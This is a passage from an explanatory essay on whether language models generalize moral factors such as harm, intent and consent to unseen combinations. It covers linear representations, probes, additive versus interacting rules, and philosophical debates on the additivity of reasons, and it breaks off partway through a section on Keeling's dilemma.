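# Compositional Generalization of Moral Factors in Language Model Representations

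## Moral factors, model representations and unfamiliar combinations

A moral factor is a feature of a situation that bears on its moral assessment, such as harm, consent, fairness or intent. Compositional generalization is the correct handling of familiar parts in new combinations, and here the parts are moral factors. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text. For these models, the question concerns both the output about a new case and the internal representation of it. A model "judges" a case when it outputs a rating or a word such as "wrong", whether or not it has understanding or a conscience.

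### A grid with one empty cell

Suppose Ben's elbow hits Ana's shoulder. The case can vary in harm (whether the blow leaves a bruise), intent (whether Ben wanted it to hurt or slipped), and consent (whether Ana had agreed to a full-contact sparring bout or was only walking past the mat). Each of these three factors has two values, so there are eight possible cases.

| | Ana had agreed to spar | Ana had not agreed |
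|---|---|---|
| No bruise, Ben slipped | seen | seen |
| No bruise, Ben wanted it to hurt | seen | seen |
| Bruise, Ben slipped | seen | seen |
| Bruise, Ben wanted it to hurt | never seen | seen |

A learner trained on the other seven cases gets examples of bruises, deliberate blows and agreed bouts, individually and in pairs, but never all three together, as in an ordinary boxing match. Researchers call the eighth case a held-out combination because they keep it out of training and use it only for testing.

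Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study images in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, but their set-up also applies to moral factors. In it, k concepts with n values each make a grid of n^k cells, and any training set covers only some of them. Ten two-valued factors give 1,024 cells, and twenty give more than a million. The hope is that a learner needs to train on only a few. In the two-factor example of *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026), the training data contain (0,0), (a,0) and (0,a), and the learner must extrapolate to (a,a). If that works in general, the number of training conditions needs to grow only linearly with the number of factors, while the number of combinations the learner can handle grows exponentially.

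*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses a strict definition of compositional generalization, which requires that training and testing share no combination of the factors that matter to the task and that the rules that turn factors into observations and labels stay the same. The second condition is uncontroversial for coloured shapes but contentious for morality, because people disagree about whether a bruise counts in the same way from one case to the next.

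### Recognition and verdict

A model can fail on the empty cell in two ways. It may fail at recognition, missing a factor such as Ana's agreement because deliberate bruises came without agreement in every training case. Or it may register all three factors but fail at the verdict, the overall judgment of the case, and still condemn Ben. A correct verdict doesn't prove recognition, since a model could find Ben blameless because the word "sparring" usually appears in harmless stories.

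Philosophers also distinguish noticing morally relevant features from deciding what to do when they conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) discusses the two separately. One of its examples, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is a person who has promised to meet a friend but could avert a serious accident on the way. Seeing that both duties apply is a separate task from working out which prevails. Ross held that each such duty depends on one aspect of an act, while a person's actual duty depends on all the act's aspects together. He saw no general rule for ranking the duties by stringency.

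The formal work on compositional generalization mostly concerns recognition. Uselis and colleagues require a readout fitted on the seen cells to give the correct value of every concept in every cell. A model could meet that requirement on Ana and Ben and still have no sensible way to reach a verdict from the three values.

### Factors and foundations

Most studies of morality in language models use the broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, called moral foundations, which are coarser than factors. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first proposed the theory in 2004, and it traces moral judgment to a small set of innate concerns. The usual list has six foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), and the theory's proponents leave it open to revision. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) uses all six in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral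 Knowledge* and notes that the theory divides them into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind people into groups (loyalty, authority and sanctity).

Moral foundations are broad categories, as the one-sentence stories that researchers use to represent them show. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) represents fairness with a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike, and liberty with a man who stops his wife from leaving home. Both stories also involve harm and intent, and the husband's involves a lack of consent as well. Knowing the foundation tells a reader what sort of wrong is at issue, but not whether the agent acted on purpose or the other person agreed. Intent and consent can vary within any foundation, so a model that reliably tells fairness from liberty may still confuse an accident with an assault.

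Some research does make finer distinctions. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses three variables from psychology: personal force (pushing someone rather than flipping a switch), whether a harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the agent benefits. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty. These are close to factors, although loyalty appears on both lists.

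### Hidden states, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a hidden state for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), often several thousand numbers long. The model produces its answer from the hidden state at the last token.

A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states along which researchers suppose a concept varies. To find one for consent, a researcher can collect texts in which someone consents and matched texts in which nobody does, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. The method relies on the assumption that concepts lie along directions, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

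A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects a concept in hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) writes a probe as a direction w and its score for a hidden state h as w·h, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A high score counts as "concept present".

Steering changes the hidden state h instead of reading it. The researcher replaces h with h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the steering strength, and then checks whether the output changes.

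Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the class averages. In a sweep over layers, the best directions for detection and steering differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best detector tilts away from directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, which helps it classify texts but also turns it away from the direction in which the two classes differ.

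So a probe that detects consent correctly in the empty cell would show that the model represents this information, but not whether the verdict depends on it. Liga and colleagues found a gap between the information models represent and the information their verdicts depend on. In 14 models they located attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose output changes the answer to a moral prompt. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about etiquette, prudence, taste or evidence. Yet the models could tell the standards apart. When the prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", each model ranked the human annotators' standard first in 81 to 92% of cases. Removing or exchanging the direction that carried this information weakened the moral verdict by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight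 models they tested this way. The experiment separates moral from non-moral standards, not harm from consent, and each pair varies only one standard, so it doesn't test new combinations.

### Additive rules and interactions

Consider an employee who lies to her manager, takes money from the till, does both, or does neither. People rate how wrongly she acted on a scale that starts at 1. Write y(a,b) for the rating, with a = 1 if she lied and b = 1 if she stole. A rule is additive if each factor contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other factor is, and the amounts are summed. The rating of the double offence then follows from the other three:

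y(1,1) = y(1,0) + y(0,1) − y(0,0)

Adding the two single-offence ratings counts the baseline twice, so it is subtracted once. If a case with neither offence is rated 1, one with only the lie 2, and one with only the theft 4, the additive prediction for a case with both is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. If people rate the double offence an 8, the lie that added one point on its own (from 1 to 2) adds four when it accompanies a theft (from 4 to 8), perhaps because it now covers something up. The interaction is the difference between the actual rating and the additive prediction, 8 − 5 = 3.

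With three factors the additive prediction becomes y(1,1,1) = y(1,0,0) + y(0,1,0) + y(0,0,1) − 2y(0,0,0). Four cells fix the whole grid of eight, and eleven would fix a grid of 1,024. Uselis and colleagues study training sets of just this minimal kind, an anchor case plus one case for each concept that differs from the anchor in that concept alone. Interactions are what make the economy fail. If any interaction at all is possible, the seven seen cells put no constraint on the eighth. If pairs of factors may interact but triples may not, the seven cells do settle it:

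y(1,1,1) = y(1,1,0) + y(1,0,1) + y(0,1,1) − y(1,0,0) − y(0,1,0) − y(0,0,1) + y(0,0,0)

The example of Ana and Ben shows how much these predictions can differ. Suppose cases vary in harm, intent and consent, and are rated from 0 to 10. Without consent, the harmless slip rates 0, the accidental bruise 1, the deliberate blow without a bruise 5 and the deliberate bruise 7. With consent, every case rates 0, because consent is a gating factor that switches off the other effects. For the empty cell, the deliberate bruise with consent, the additive rule predicts 6 and the rule with pairwise interactions predicts 1, while the correct rating is 0.

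### Interactions that rescaling removes

Whether an interaction exists, and how large it is, can depend on the scale. If we take base-2 logarithms of the earlier ratings 1, 2, 4 and 8, we get 0, 1, 2 and 3. The additive prediction for the double offence is now 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, which equals its actual value, so there is no longer an interaction. The logarithm changes the spacing between the four cases but keeps their order.

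Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, raised this problem for memory research, where the probability of a correct answer is an indirect measure of what a person has stored. He showed that an interaction in one set of invented recall data could survive, vanish or reverse, depending on the curve that links this probability to the quality of the stored information. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km trip, on which the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when it is from 40 to 50 km/h but only about 14 minutes when it is from 60 to 70. They also reviewed a year of a journal on ageing and found that only four of its 66 significant two-by-two interactions were clearly of the kind that no rescaling can remove.

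Language models raise the same difficulty, since researchers can score an answer by its probability or by its log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability). If the log-odds of "wrong" are −3 with neither factor, −1 with either one alone and +1 with both, each factor adds 2 and the effects are perfectly additive. The corresponding probabilities are roughly 5, 27, 27 and 73%, but additive effects would give 49% with both factors. An experimenter would therefore report an interaction when plotting probabilities but not when plotting log-odds.

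Some interactions, such as an effect that changes direction, remain under any strictly increasing (order-preserving) rescaling. For example, lying to a friend who asks where your brother is might raise the rating from 1 to 3, while telling the same lie to a gunman might lower it from 7 to 2. No such rescaling can make both changes go in the same direction.

A strictly increasing rescaling also cannot make ratings additive when a factor has an effect in one context and none in another. Suppose that taking ten pounds from a friend's wallet rates 1 with permission and 6 without, while leaving the money alone rates 1 in both cases. The rescaling preserves ties and order, so the effect of taking the money remains zero with permission and above zero without it. An additive rule requires the effect to be the same in both cases.

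The zero has to be a true zero, however. Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions "borderline nonremovable" because a non-significant test does not establish that an effect is absent, and because small differences may not show up at the end of a scale. A rating of 1 on a scale that starts at 1 could hide such a difference. A further task can sometimes help. Birnbaum (1974) had people rate how likeable a person with two given traits would be, and found interactions that a rescaling could have removed. He then asked people to judge how much two such persons differed in likeableness. The order of those judgments was inconsistent with additive models, and he concluded that the interactions were real.

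### Why unfamiliar combinations matter for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and some proposals would do it by editing a model's goals from the inside. John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) suggests finding the system's internal concept of the target, such as human values or what the user intends, and pointing the system's own search process at it. He assumes that the system has both, and warns that the target may stop making sense if the system's concepts change. Some of the tools for this exist. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) steers a model along an internal "value vector". Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, located the encoding of a coding sub-goal, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome,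 in 122 attention heads. When they transplanted it into a context in another programming language, it triggered the same operation up to 96% of the time. Values are harder to isolate. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and found shifts in others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these shifts (a correlation of 0.05), while similarity between their internal representations predicted them moderately (0.45). An engineer can test an edited goal only on situations that someone has thought of. In other situations, the edit works only if the concept it points to still applies correctly, including to combinations of harm, consent and intent that nobody has met.

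### Three views

Whether compositional generalization can hold up depends on how moral factors work, and there are three main views. The first is that each factor has a fixed weight and the weights add up, so a model that has learned them can calculate the verdict for the empty cell. Ross's phrase "greatest balance" of duties suggests this view, although he denies that any general rule ranks duties. The second is that factors change one another's weights, so a model must also have learned how they do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls ignoring such changes the "additive fallacy". The third is that there are no stable factors to combine. It draws on moral particularism, which denies that there are defensible moral principles. If this view is right, "harm" in the empty cell need not be the same factor as in the other seven, and a model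 would have to reach a correct verdict there by some means other than combining known factors.

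## The view that moral factors add up

### Factors as weights on a scale

People often describe making a hard moral decision as weighing one factor, such as a promise, against another, such as a stranger's injury. The simple model, also known as the additive model, is a literal version of this idea. Each relevant factor has its own weight, and the verdict depends only on the total.

Keeling formalises the additive model in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* before arguing against it. Each factor xᵢ equals 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and its weight wᵢ is positive if its presence counts in favour of the act. The act is permitted if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ is greater than zero. In his example, the act is going to the dentist and the factors are having a toothache and having to pay. Suppose the toothache has a weight of 3 and having to pay has a weight of −1. If both are present,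 the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which favours going. If both are absent, the sum is −3 + 1 = −2, which favours staying at home. The model assumes that reasons are separable, meaning that neither the existence nor the weight of one reason depends on which others are present.

The model is appealing partly because it fits the experience of deciding, in which considerations seem to pull in different directions with more or less force. It also justifies the common method in ethics of comparing two cases that differ in a single factor. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes the best-known example, from James Rachels's 1975 discussion of euthanasia. Two men each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does it, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems to have acted worse than the other, and Rachels concluded that the bare difference between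 killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. Generalizing from one pair of cases to all others requires the factor to contribute the same amount everywhere, the assumption Kagan rejects.

### An argument that reasons must add

In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood derives additivity from more general premises. On his account, a reason for an act is a fact that makes the act better than its alternatives in some respect, such as fidelity, fairness or self-interest. He calls these respects values. He assumes that numbers can measure both how strongly each value favours an option and how strong the overall reason for it is. He also assumes that, on each of these measures, the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He adds two principles that economists name after Vilfredo Pareto. If every value favours two options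 equally, the overall reasons for them are equally strong. If every value favours option A at least as strongly as option B, and one value favours A more strongly, the overall reason for A is stronger.

It follows that the overall reason for an option is a weighted sum of how strongly each value favours it. The theorem adapts one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining the welfare of individuals. To see why the strengths are added, suppose that only fidelity and beneficence matter, and that option P scores 2 on fidelity and 0 on beneficence, option Q scores 0 and 2, and option R scores 1 and 1. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected score of 1 on each value, the same as R, so there must be as much reason for R as for the toss. The overall reason for the toss is halfway between those for P and Q, so the overall reason for R must be too. Multiplying the two scores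 would break this requirement, because R would get 1 while P and Q, and therefore the toss, would get 0.

Wedgwood thinks the weights, which the theorem doesn't supply, express a judgment of relative importance by the agent's practical reason. He allows that several weightings may be equally legitimate. For example, saintly people may give moral values unusual weight against self-interest.

The theorem is about values, though, rather than the plain facts of a case. Whether breaking a promise counts as infidelity depends on whether someone extracted the promise under duress, whether keeping it was feasible, and whether the promise was permissible. Wedgwood accepts that there may be no simple principle that covers all this. He also allows that a value may be irrelevant in some cases, as family loyalty perhaps is when a committee awards government contracts, and that the weights may vary with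 the values at stake, though he doesn't claim that either happens. Allowing for these possibilities protects the theorem from many counterexamples, but it also limits what we can predict from it. If the weights may change with each new set of values, learning the right weights for every familiar combination doesn't give a learner the weights for an unfamiliar one.

### When factors seem not to add

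Nobody now defends the claim that all reasons add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives two kinds of counterexample. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. The fact that shooting someone would cause pain is a reason not to do it, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding these reasons counts the same pain twice.

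Defenders reply that only fundamental reasons add, and only when they don't overlap. Heat and rain matter because they make running miserable, so we should weigh the misery instead. Roger Crisp even takes the aim of moral theory to be finding the properties that we can safely assume add. The philosopher Chris Tucker defends a principle of this kind, which applies only if whatever switches reasons on or off, or makes them stronger or weaker, stays fixed. Ana's consent is plausibly such a switch, so the sparring example doesn't refute the principle. But the principle doesn't help us infer the verdict in the case with consent from the cases without it.

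Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, turns the reply into a general rule. He likes cycling and listening to music but dislikes doing both at once. He explains that he also cares about being able to focus. Similarly, on a view attributed to Kant, happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Schwarz reconciles this with addition by including a further value, that people get what they deserve. He concludes that if swapping one component for another improves some situations and worsens others, the list of components is incomplete. By the same reasoning, the sparring example may show only that the relevant factor is harm to which the victim has not agreed, rather than harm in general.

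The weakness of this move is that a defender can always make it. Schwarz himself says that, if all else fails, every complete combination can count as a single component, which leaves nothing to add. Brown works out how little additivity then requires. He first rejects a naive version, in which the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. Since "X and X" is the same as X, the value of X would have to be twice itself, so everything would have a value of zero. His corrected version replaces the second term with the value of "not-X or Y", which has no content in common with X. Kant's view satisfies this version, and so does practically any other assignment of values to complete situations.

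The reason is that Brown's scheme has as many smallest parts as there are complete situations. The grid for Ana and Ben would have eight parts, each of the form "this is not cell 1", and the value of a cell would be the sum of the seven parts that are true of it. Even if the values of seven cells were known, the eighth could still take any value. Additivity helps with new combinations only if the factors are fixed beforehand and there are far fewer factors than combinations.

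### Hidden states as sums of concept vectors

For language models, the counterpart of the simple model is the linear representation hypothesis, on which the hidden state h is a sum of concept vectors:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the vector for concept i, and zᵢ is the degree to which the concept is present in the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this name is often used for two claims. The first is the equation itself, which they call linear representation. The second, which they call linear accessibility, is that a linear probe can recover each zᵢ from h. The equation can be true of a concept even if no linear probe can recover its zᵢ.

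If the equation holds, a probe's score for an unseen combination follows in three steps. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the case where Ben slips, and Ana has no bruise and never agreed to spar.

1. Each factor adds its own vector, so the hidden state for the empty cell is h₀ + a(harm) + a(intent) + a(consent).
2. A probe for consent with direction w therefore gives this cell the score w·h₀ + w·a(harm) + w·a(intent) + w·a(consent).
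3. Cases outside the empty cell already reveal every term. For example, w·a(harm) is the score for an accidental bruise without consent minus the score for h₀.

So four familiar cases determine the score for the deliberate, consensual bruise, even though no one trained the probe on it, but they don't guarantee that the score is correct. Garg and colleagues call the terms w·a(harm) and w·a(intent) interference, meaning the consent probe's response to things other than consent. The table shows two invented probes, for which a positive score means "consent present". In both, consent adds 4 to the score. A bruise and an intention to hurt each subtract 0.5 from the first probe's score and 1.5 from the second's.

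| | Weak interference, no consent | Weak interference, consent | Strong interference, no consent | Strong interference, consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bruise, slip | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Bruise, slip | −2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| No bruise, intent | −2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Bruise, intent | −3 | 1 (unseen) | −5 | −1 (unseen) |

Both probes classify all seven familiar cases correctly. In the unseen case, the probe with strong interference fails to detect Ana's consent, even though the hidden states are perfectly additive. An additive representation makes the score predictable, but strong interference can still make it wrong.

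Low interference doesn't require the concept vectors to be at right angles. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the vectors for "cat" and "happy" point in partly similar directions, but a probe for "cat" still works perfectly if it is at right angles to the vector for "happy". They also calculated how many dimensions a hidden state needs for linear probes to recover every concept present. If a text contains at most k of m possible concepts, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and the lower limit is on the order of k² log(m/k) divided by log k. Non-linear methods need only about k log(m/k). Linear access therefore takes many dimensions when many concepts are present together, but the total number of concepts can still grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

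### Which features are linear

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features that way. Studies have found linear representations of the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, refusal, liberal or conservative perspective, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Several models place numbers on a spiral when they do two-digit addition, and Llama 3 70B arranges the periodic table similarly. One type of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers like those of an onion.

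Whether a model represents a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the related words occur together in its training text. Researchers found linear representations in two models for common pairings, such as a country and its capital, but found none for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. If moral factors follow the same pattern, a model could represent harm linearly but not some less common form of consent.

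The result can also depend on how a researcher defines the feature. A small model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed at first not to represent the board linearly, because probes for black and white pieces were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. As Schwarz argues about ethics, an apparent failure of linearity may come from a poor choice of factors. The Othello researchers, however, could test their new description on the model, unlike a philosopher who redescribes a value after the fact.

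The weak form is hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim name one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. By that standard, evidence about truthfulness provides little support for claims about consent. Their list of linear features includes deception, honesty and harmful behaviour, but not consent or intent. Researchers have measured directions for moral foundations, but these foundations are coarser than factors.

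*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives more general support for the additive picture. It proves that if a model builds its representations from a large set of concept vectors, using only a few at a time and in sufficiently varied combinations, then no other equally economical set can produce the same representations. The paper tests a consequence of this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. In two text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries also appeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59% of their features, whereas a standard statistical method for finding directions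 usually found none in common. These results are evidence that the features are not an accident of the method used to find them, but they don't establish that moral factors are among the stable features.

### Why new combinations may require additive representations

Most of this evidence consists of additive structure that someone looked for and found. Uselis and colleagues argue in the other direction. They start from a model that does handle new combinations and ask what its representations must be like. They make three demands on the linear readouts trained on those representations:

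- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concept values, there is some point in the space of representations that the readout would label with exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations labels every concept correctly in every cell of the grid.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for each concept in the same input.

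In the sparring example, stability means that the estimated probability that Ana consented to a given blow doesn't depend on which of the other cases the readout was trained on.

They consider two rules about which training sets to permit for k factors with two values each. The first permits any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them, or any five of the eight for three factors. Each value of a factor occurs in exactly half the combinations, so a set this large always contains both values of every factor. The second permits the minimal set, which consists of an anchor combination and the k combinations that each differ from it in one factor. For three factors, that is four combinations.

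Under either rule, if training uses gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the three demands can be met only if each hidden state is the sum of one vector per concept (linear factorization) and the directions of different concepts are at right angles (orthogonal). For Ana and Ben, six vectors, one for each value of each factor, would then generate all eight hidden states, and the change from no bruise to bruise would be at right angles to the change from no consent to consent.

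The proof relies on the known result that, in this kind of training, gradient descent converges towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes when a linear boundary can separate them. Stability then requires every training case to lie on the edge of the gap, since otherwise a different selection of cases would move the boundary. A change in harm or intent then can't alter the consent score, and switching consent always moves the hidden state by the same vector. The widest-gap boundary is also perpendicular to that vector, which implies the right angles between concepts. Conversely, representations with both properties meet all three demands.

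This explains why the theorem requires right angles between concept vectors when Garg and colleagues do not. Garg and colleagues allow any probe that works, however it is found. Uselis and colleagues require the probe that ordinary training produces, and it must be the same for every permitted training set. Their result therefore depends heavily on this stability, which they describe as an idealization. The probe with weak interference in the table gets consent right in all eight cells even though its scores shift with harm and intent. Correct recognition therefore guarantees the theorem's geometry only if the readout also stays equally confident whichever cases it learned from.

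Linear probes for k concepts need at least k dimensions, no matter how many values each concept has. Hidden states with thousands of dimensions have ample room for a few dozen moral factors.

### Partial additivity in vision models

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in three families of image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They used sets of images that vary systematically, including one of simple figures that differ in shape, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position. To estimate the vector for a concept value such as "square", they averaged the representations of all images with that value. They then measured how well sums of these vectors explained the variation between images, counting only the part of the representation that the concept probes use.

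The sums explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The ranges overlap slightly, but every model beat the baseline on each dataset. Directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55 within one concept and 0.09 to 0.12 between different concepts (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Near-orthogonality is weak evidence by itself because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random concepts can be almost orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces. The comparison with an untrained network is more informative. In that network, the average similarity between concepts was 0.32, so training seems to have pushed the concepts apart.

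They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. Across all three datasets, the probes recognised the concepts more accurately in models whose representations were more nearly additive. The theorem gives reason to expect this, but a correlation between models can't rule out that better training improves additivity and accuracy independently. None of these models has the ideal geometry, since around half the variation remains unexplained.

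### From recognising factors to reaching a verdict

The theorem covers any fixed encoder with a linear readout, so it could apply to a language model's hidden states, but the experiments tested image models on shapes and animals, which are far removed from moral judgment. The theorem's grid also leaves out relations between things. Uselis and colleagues use a person on a cat, instead of a cat on a person, as an example of an unfamiliar combination, and they acknowledge that a list of concepts doesn't record which attribute belongs to which object. In a moral case, the list "harm, intent, consent" is the same whether Ana agreed to the bout or only Ben did.

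A deeper limit is that the theorem covers only recognition. The verdict can't be another concept in the grid, because it depends on the factors, and the grid assumes that every value of one concept can occur with every value of the others. If a linear readout computes the verdict directly from an additive hidden state, the three-step derivation applies to the verdict too, so its score must also be additive. With the ratings given earlier for Ana and Ben, that score would be 6 for the consensual bruise, when the right answer is 0.

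A yes-or-no verdict is less demanding because it depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls. A linear readout can learn "wrong if there is harm and no consent", for example. Keeling objects that the simple model, with its cut-off fixed at zero, can't handle cases where either of two factors is enough as well as cases where both are needed. A readout with an adjustable threshold can represent each kind, but no threshold lets it represent a verdict that depends on exactly one of two factors being present.

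The lie about a brother's whereabouts has this form. Suppose that it is wrong to lie to a friend and wrong to tell a gunman the truth, while the other two answers are fine. Let the lie have weight w₁ and the gunman weight w₂, with each factor scored 1 or −1 as before, and let an answer be wrong if its total is at least t. Lying to the gunman is fine, so w₁ + w₂ < t. Telling a friend the truth is fine, so −w₁ − w₂ < t. Adding these inequalities gives t > 0. Lying to a friend and telling the gunman the truth are both wrong, so w₁ − w₂ ≥ t and −w₁ + w₂ ≥ t, and adding these gives t ≤ 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions, even if separate probes detect the lie and the gunman perfectly.

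A language model can avoid this problem because its later layers are non-linear. They could combine the lie and the gunman into a new feature, such as "protects the brother", which a linear readout could then use like any other. Schwarz does the same in ethics when he adds desert as a factor alongside happiness and virtue. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model has learned such a feature, or that the feature would respond correctly to a combination absent from its training data.

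## The view that factors change one another's effect

### Two assumptions behind the simple model

Lying usually makes an answer worse, but it can make an answer to a gunman better. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, used cases where one factor changes another's effect to attack the simple model. *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* (2011) describes two assumptions of the model that Kagan separates. Additivity says that an act's moral status depends on the sum of its factors' contributions. Atomism says that other factors can't change the size of a factor's contribution, or whether it counts for or against the act. If G is the rule that turns the contributions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ into a verdict, additivity means that G is a sum, and atomism means that each cᵢ depends only on factor i.

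Self-defence is one of Kagan's cases. Killing someone is normally much harder to justify than letting someone die. But suppose a murderer attacks a walker on a cliff path. For the walker, pushing him over the edge seems no harder to justify than refusing to pull him up after he slips. Suppose killing contributes −10 in ordinary cases. Someone who gives up additivity can hold that killing still contributes −10 here, that self-defence contributes a multiplier of 0, and that G multiplies the two. Someone who gives up atomism can keep the sum and hold that killing contributes 0 in self-defence.

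These accounts give the same verdicts, but they suggest different things to look for inside a language model. If a model works by multiplying, its hidden states might register a killing just as strongly in self-defence as in murder, with a later step reducing its effect on the verdict. If the contributions themselves vary, the hidden states might register the killing more weakly in self-defence. The multiplying account also has a conceptual problem, because its defenders have to explain what a "contribution" is if it stays the same in every case and yet the verdict isn't the sum of the contributions. *Exploring Alternatives to the Simple Model* considers whether Ross's theory of duties can explain this.

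Self-defence differs from ordinary outweighing because the −10 seems to drop out of the sum, instead of staying in it and being outweighed by a larger good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self Defense* compares self-defence with harming an innocent person as the lesser evil. The innocent person keeps the right not to be killed, which explains why the good achieved must be much greater than the harm, and why many people think the victim deserves compensation. A greater good can't explain why the walker may kill her attacker, because killing one person to save one person doesn't save more lives.

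### What contrasting cases can prove

Kagan was mainly criticizing arguments like Rachels's about the two drowned cousins, in which killing seems no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objects that such arguments assume that a relevant factor makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. He also asks why the factors' contributions should be added rather than, say, multiplied. Frances Kamm defends a similar idea, the Principle of Contextual Interaction, on which a property can behave differently in different contexts.

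The method also gives contradictory results. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a mountain rescuer driving two injured people to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a third person, Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. The two passengers would die if the rescuer stopped to free him, so the rescuer drives on. In the other version, the boulder blocks the road, and the rescuer can get past only by pushing it onto Charlie. Driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not, although the same lives are at stake. If the cousins case shows that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter, this pair of cases shows equally well that it does. Kagan argues that both inferences fail, because a factor that matters in one setting can make no difference in another.

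An interaction isn't the only possible explanation. The philosopher Warren Quinn held that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify a harm, not how bad an unjustified harm is. He compared it to a right of privacy that the police can override more easily than ordinary citizens can, although an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Neither cousin-killer has any justification, so on Quinn's account the two can be equally bad even if killing is always harder to justify. The cousin and boulder examples would then measure different things. Alternatively, the murderous motive may hide a small difference. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's comparison with two wines that taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice. Scott Hill argues that the cousin cases aren't properly matched, because only one of the men had the option of merely letting his cousin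 die.

Brown thinks the contrast argument fails even if value is additive, since his corrected definition of additivity is compatible with Kant's view of happiness. He suggests calling the mistake the "Naive Additive Fallacy" instead. Value can still be called additive under his definition, but the inference from one pair of cases to the next still fails.

If researchers estimate a language model's direction for consent only from texts about sparring, that direction captures how consent changes descriptions of sparring. Kagan's argument gives them a reason to check whether it also captures the effect of consent in descriptions of surgery.

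### Keeling's dilemma

Keeling describes a problem that arises even when factors do not change one another's weights. It concerns two kinds of case, in both of which two factors count equally in favour of an act. In a conjunctive case, the act is right only if both factors are present. A witness in court, asked to affirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state, ought to do so only if affirming it is honest (she did see it) and just (the state is legitimate). In a disjunctive case, either factor is enough. If you promised your grandmother to give money to homeless people when you could afford it, the promise is a sufficient reason to give, and so is kindness.

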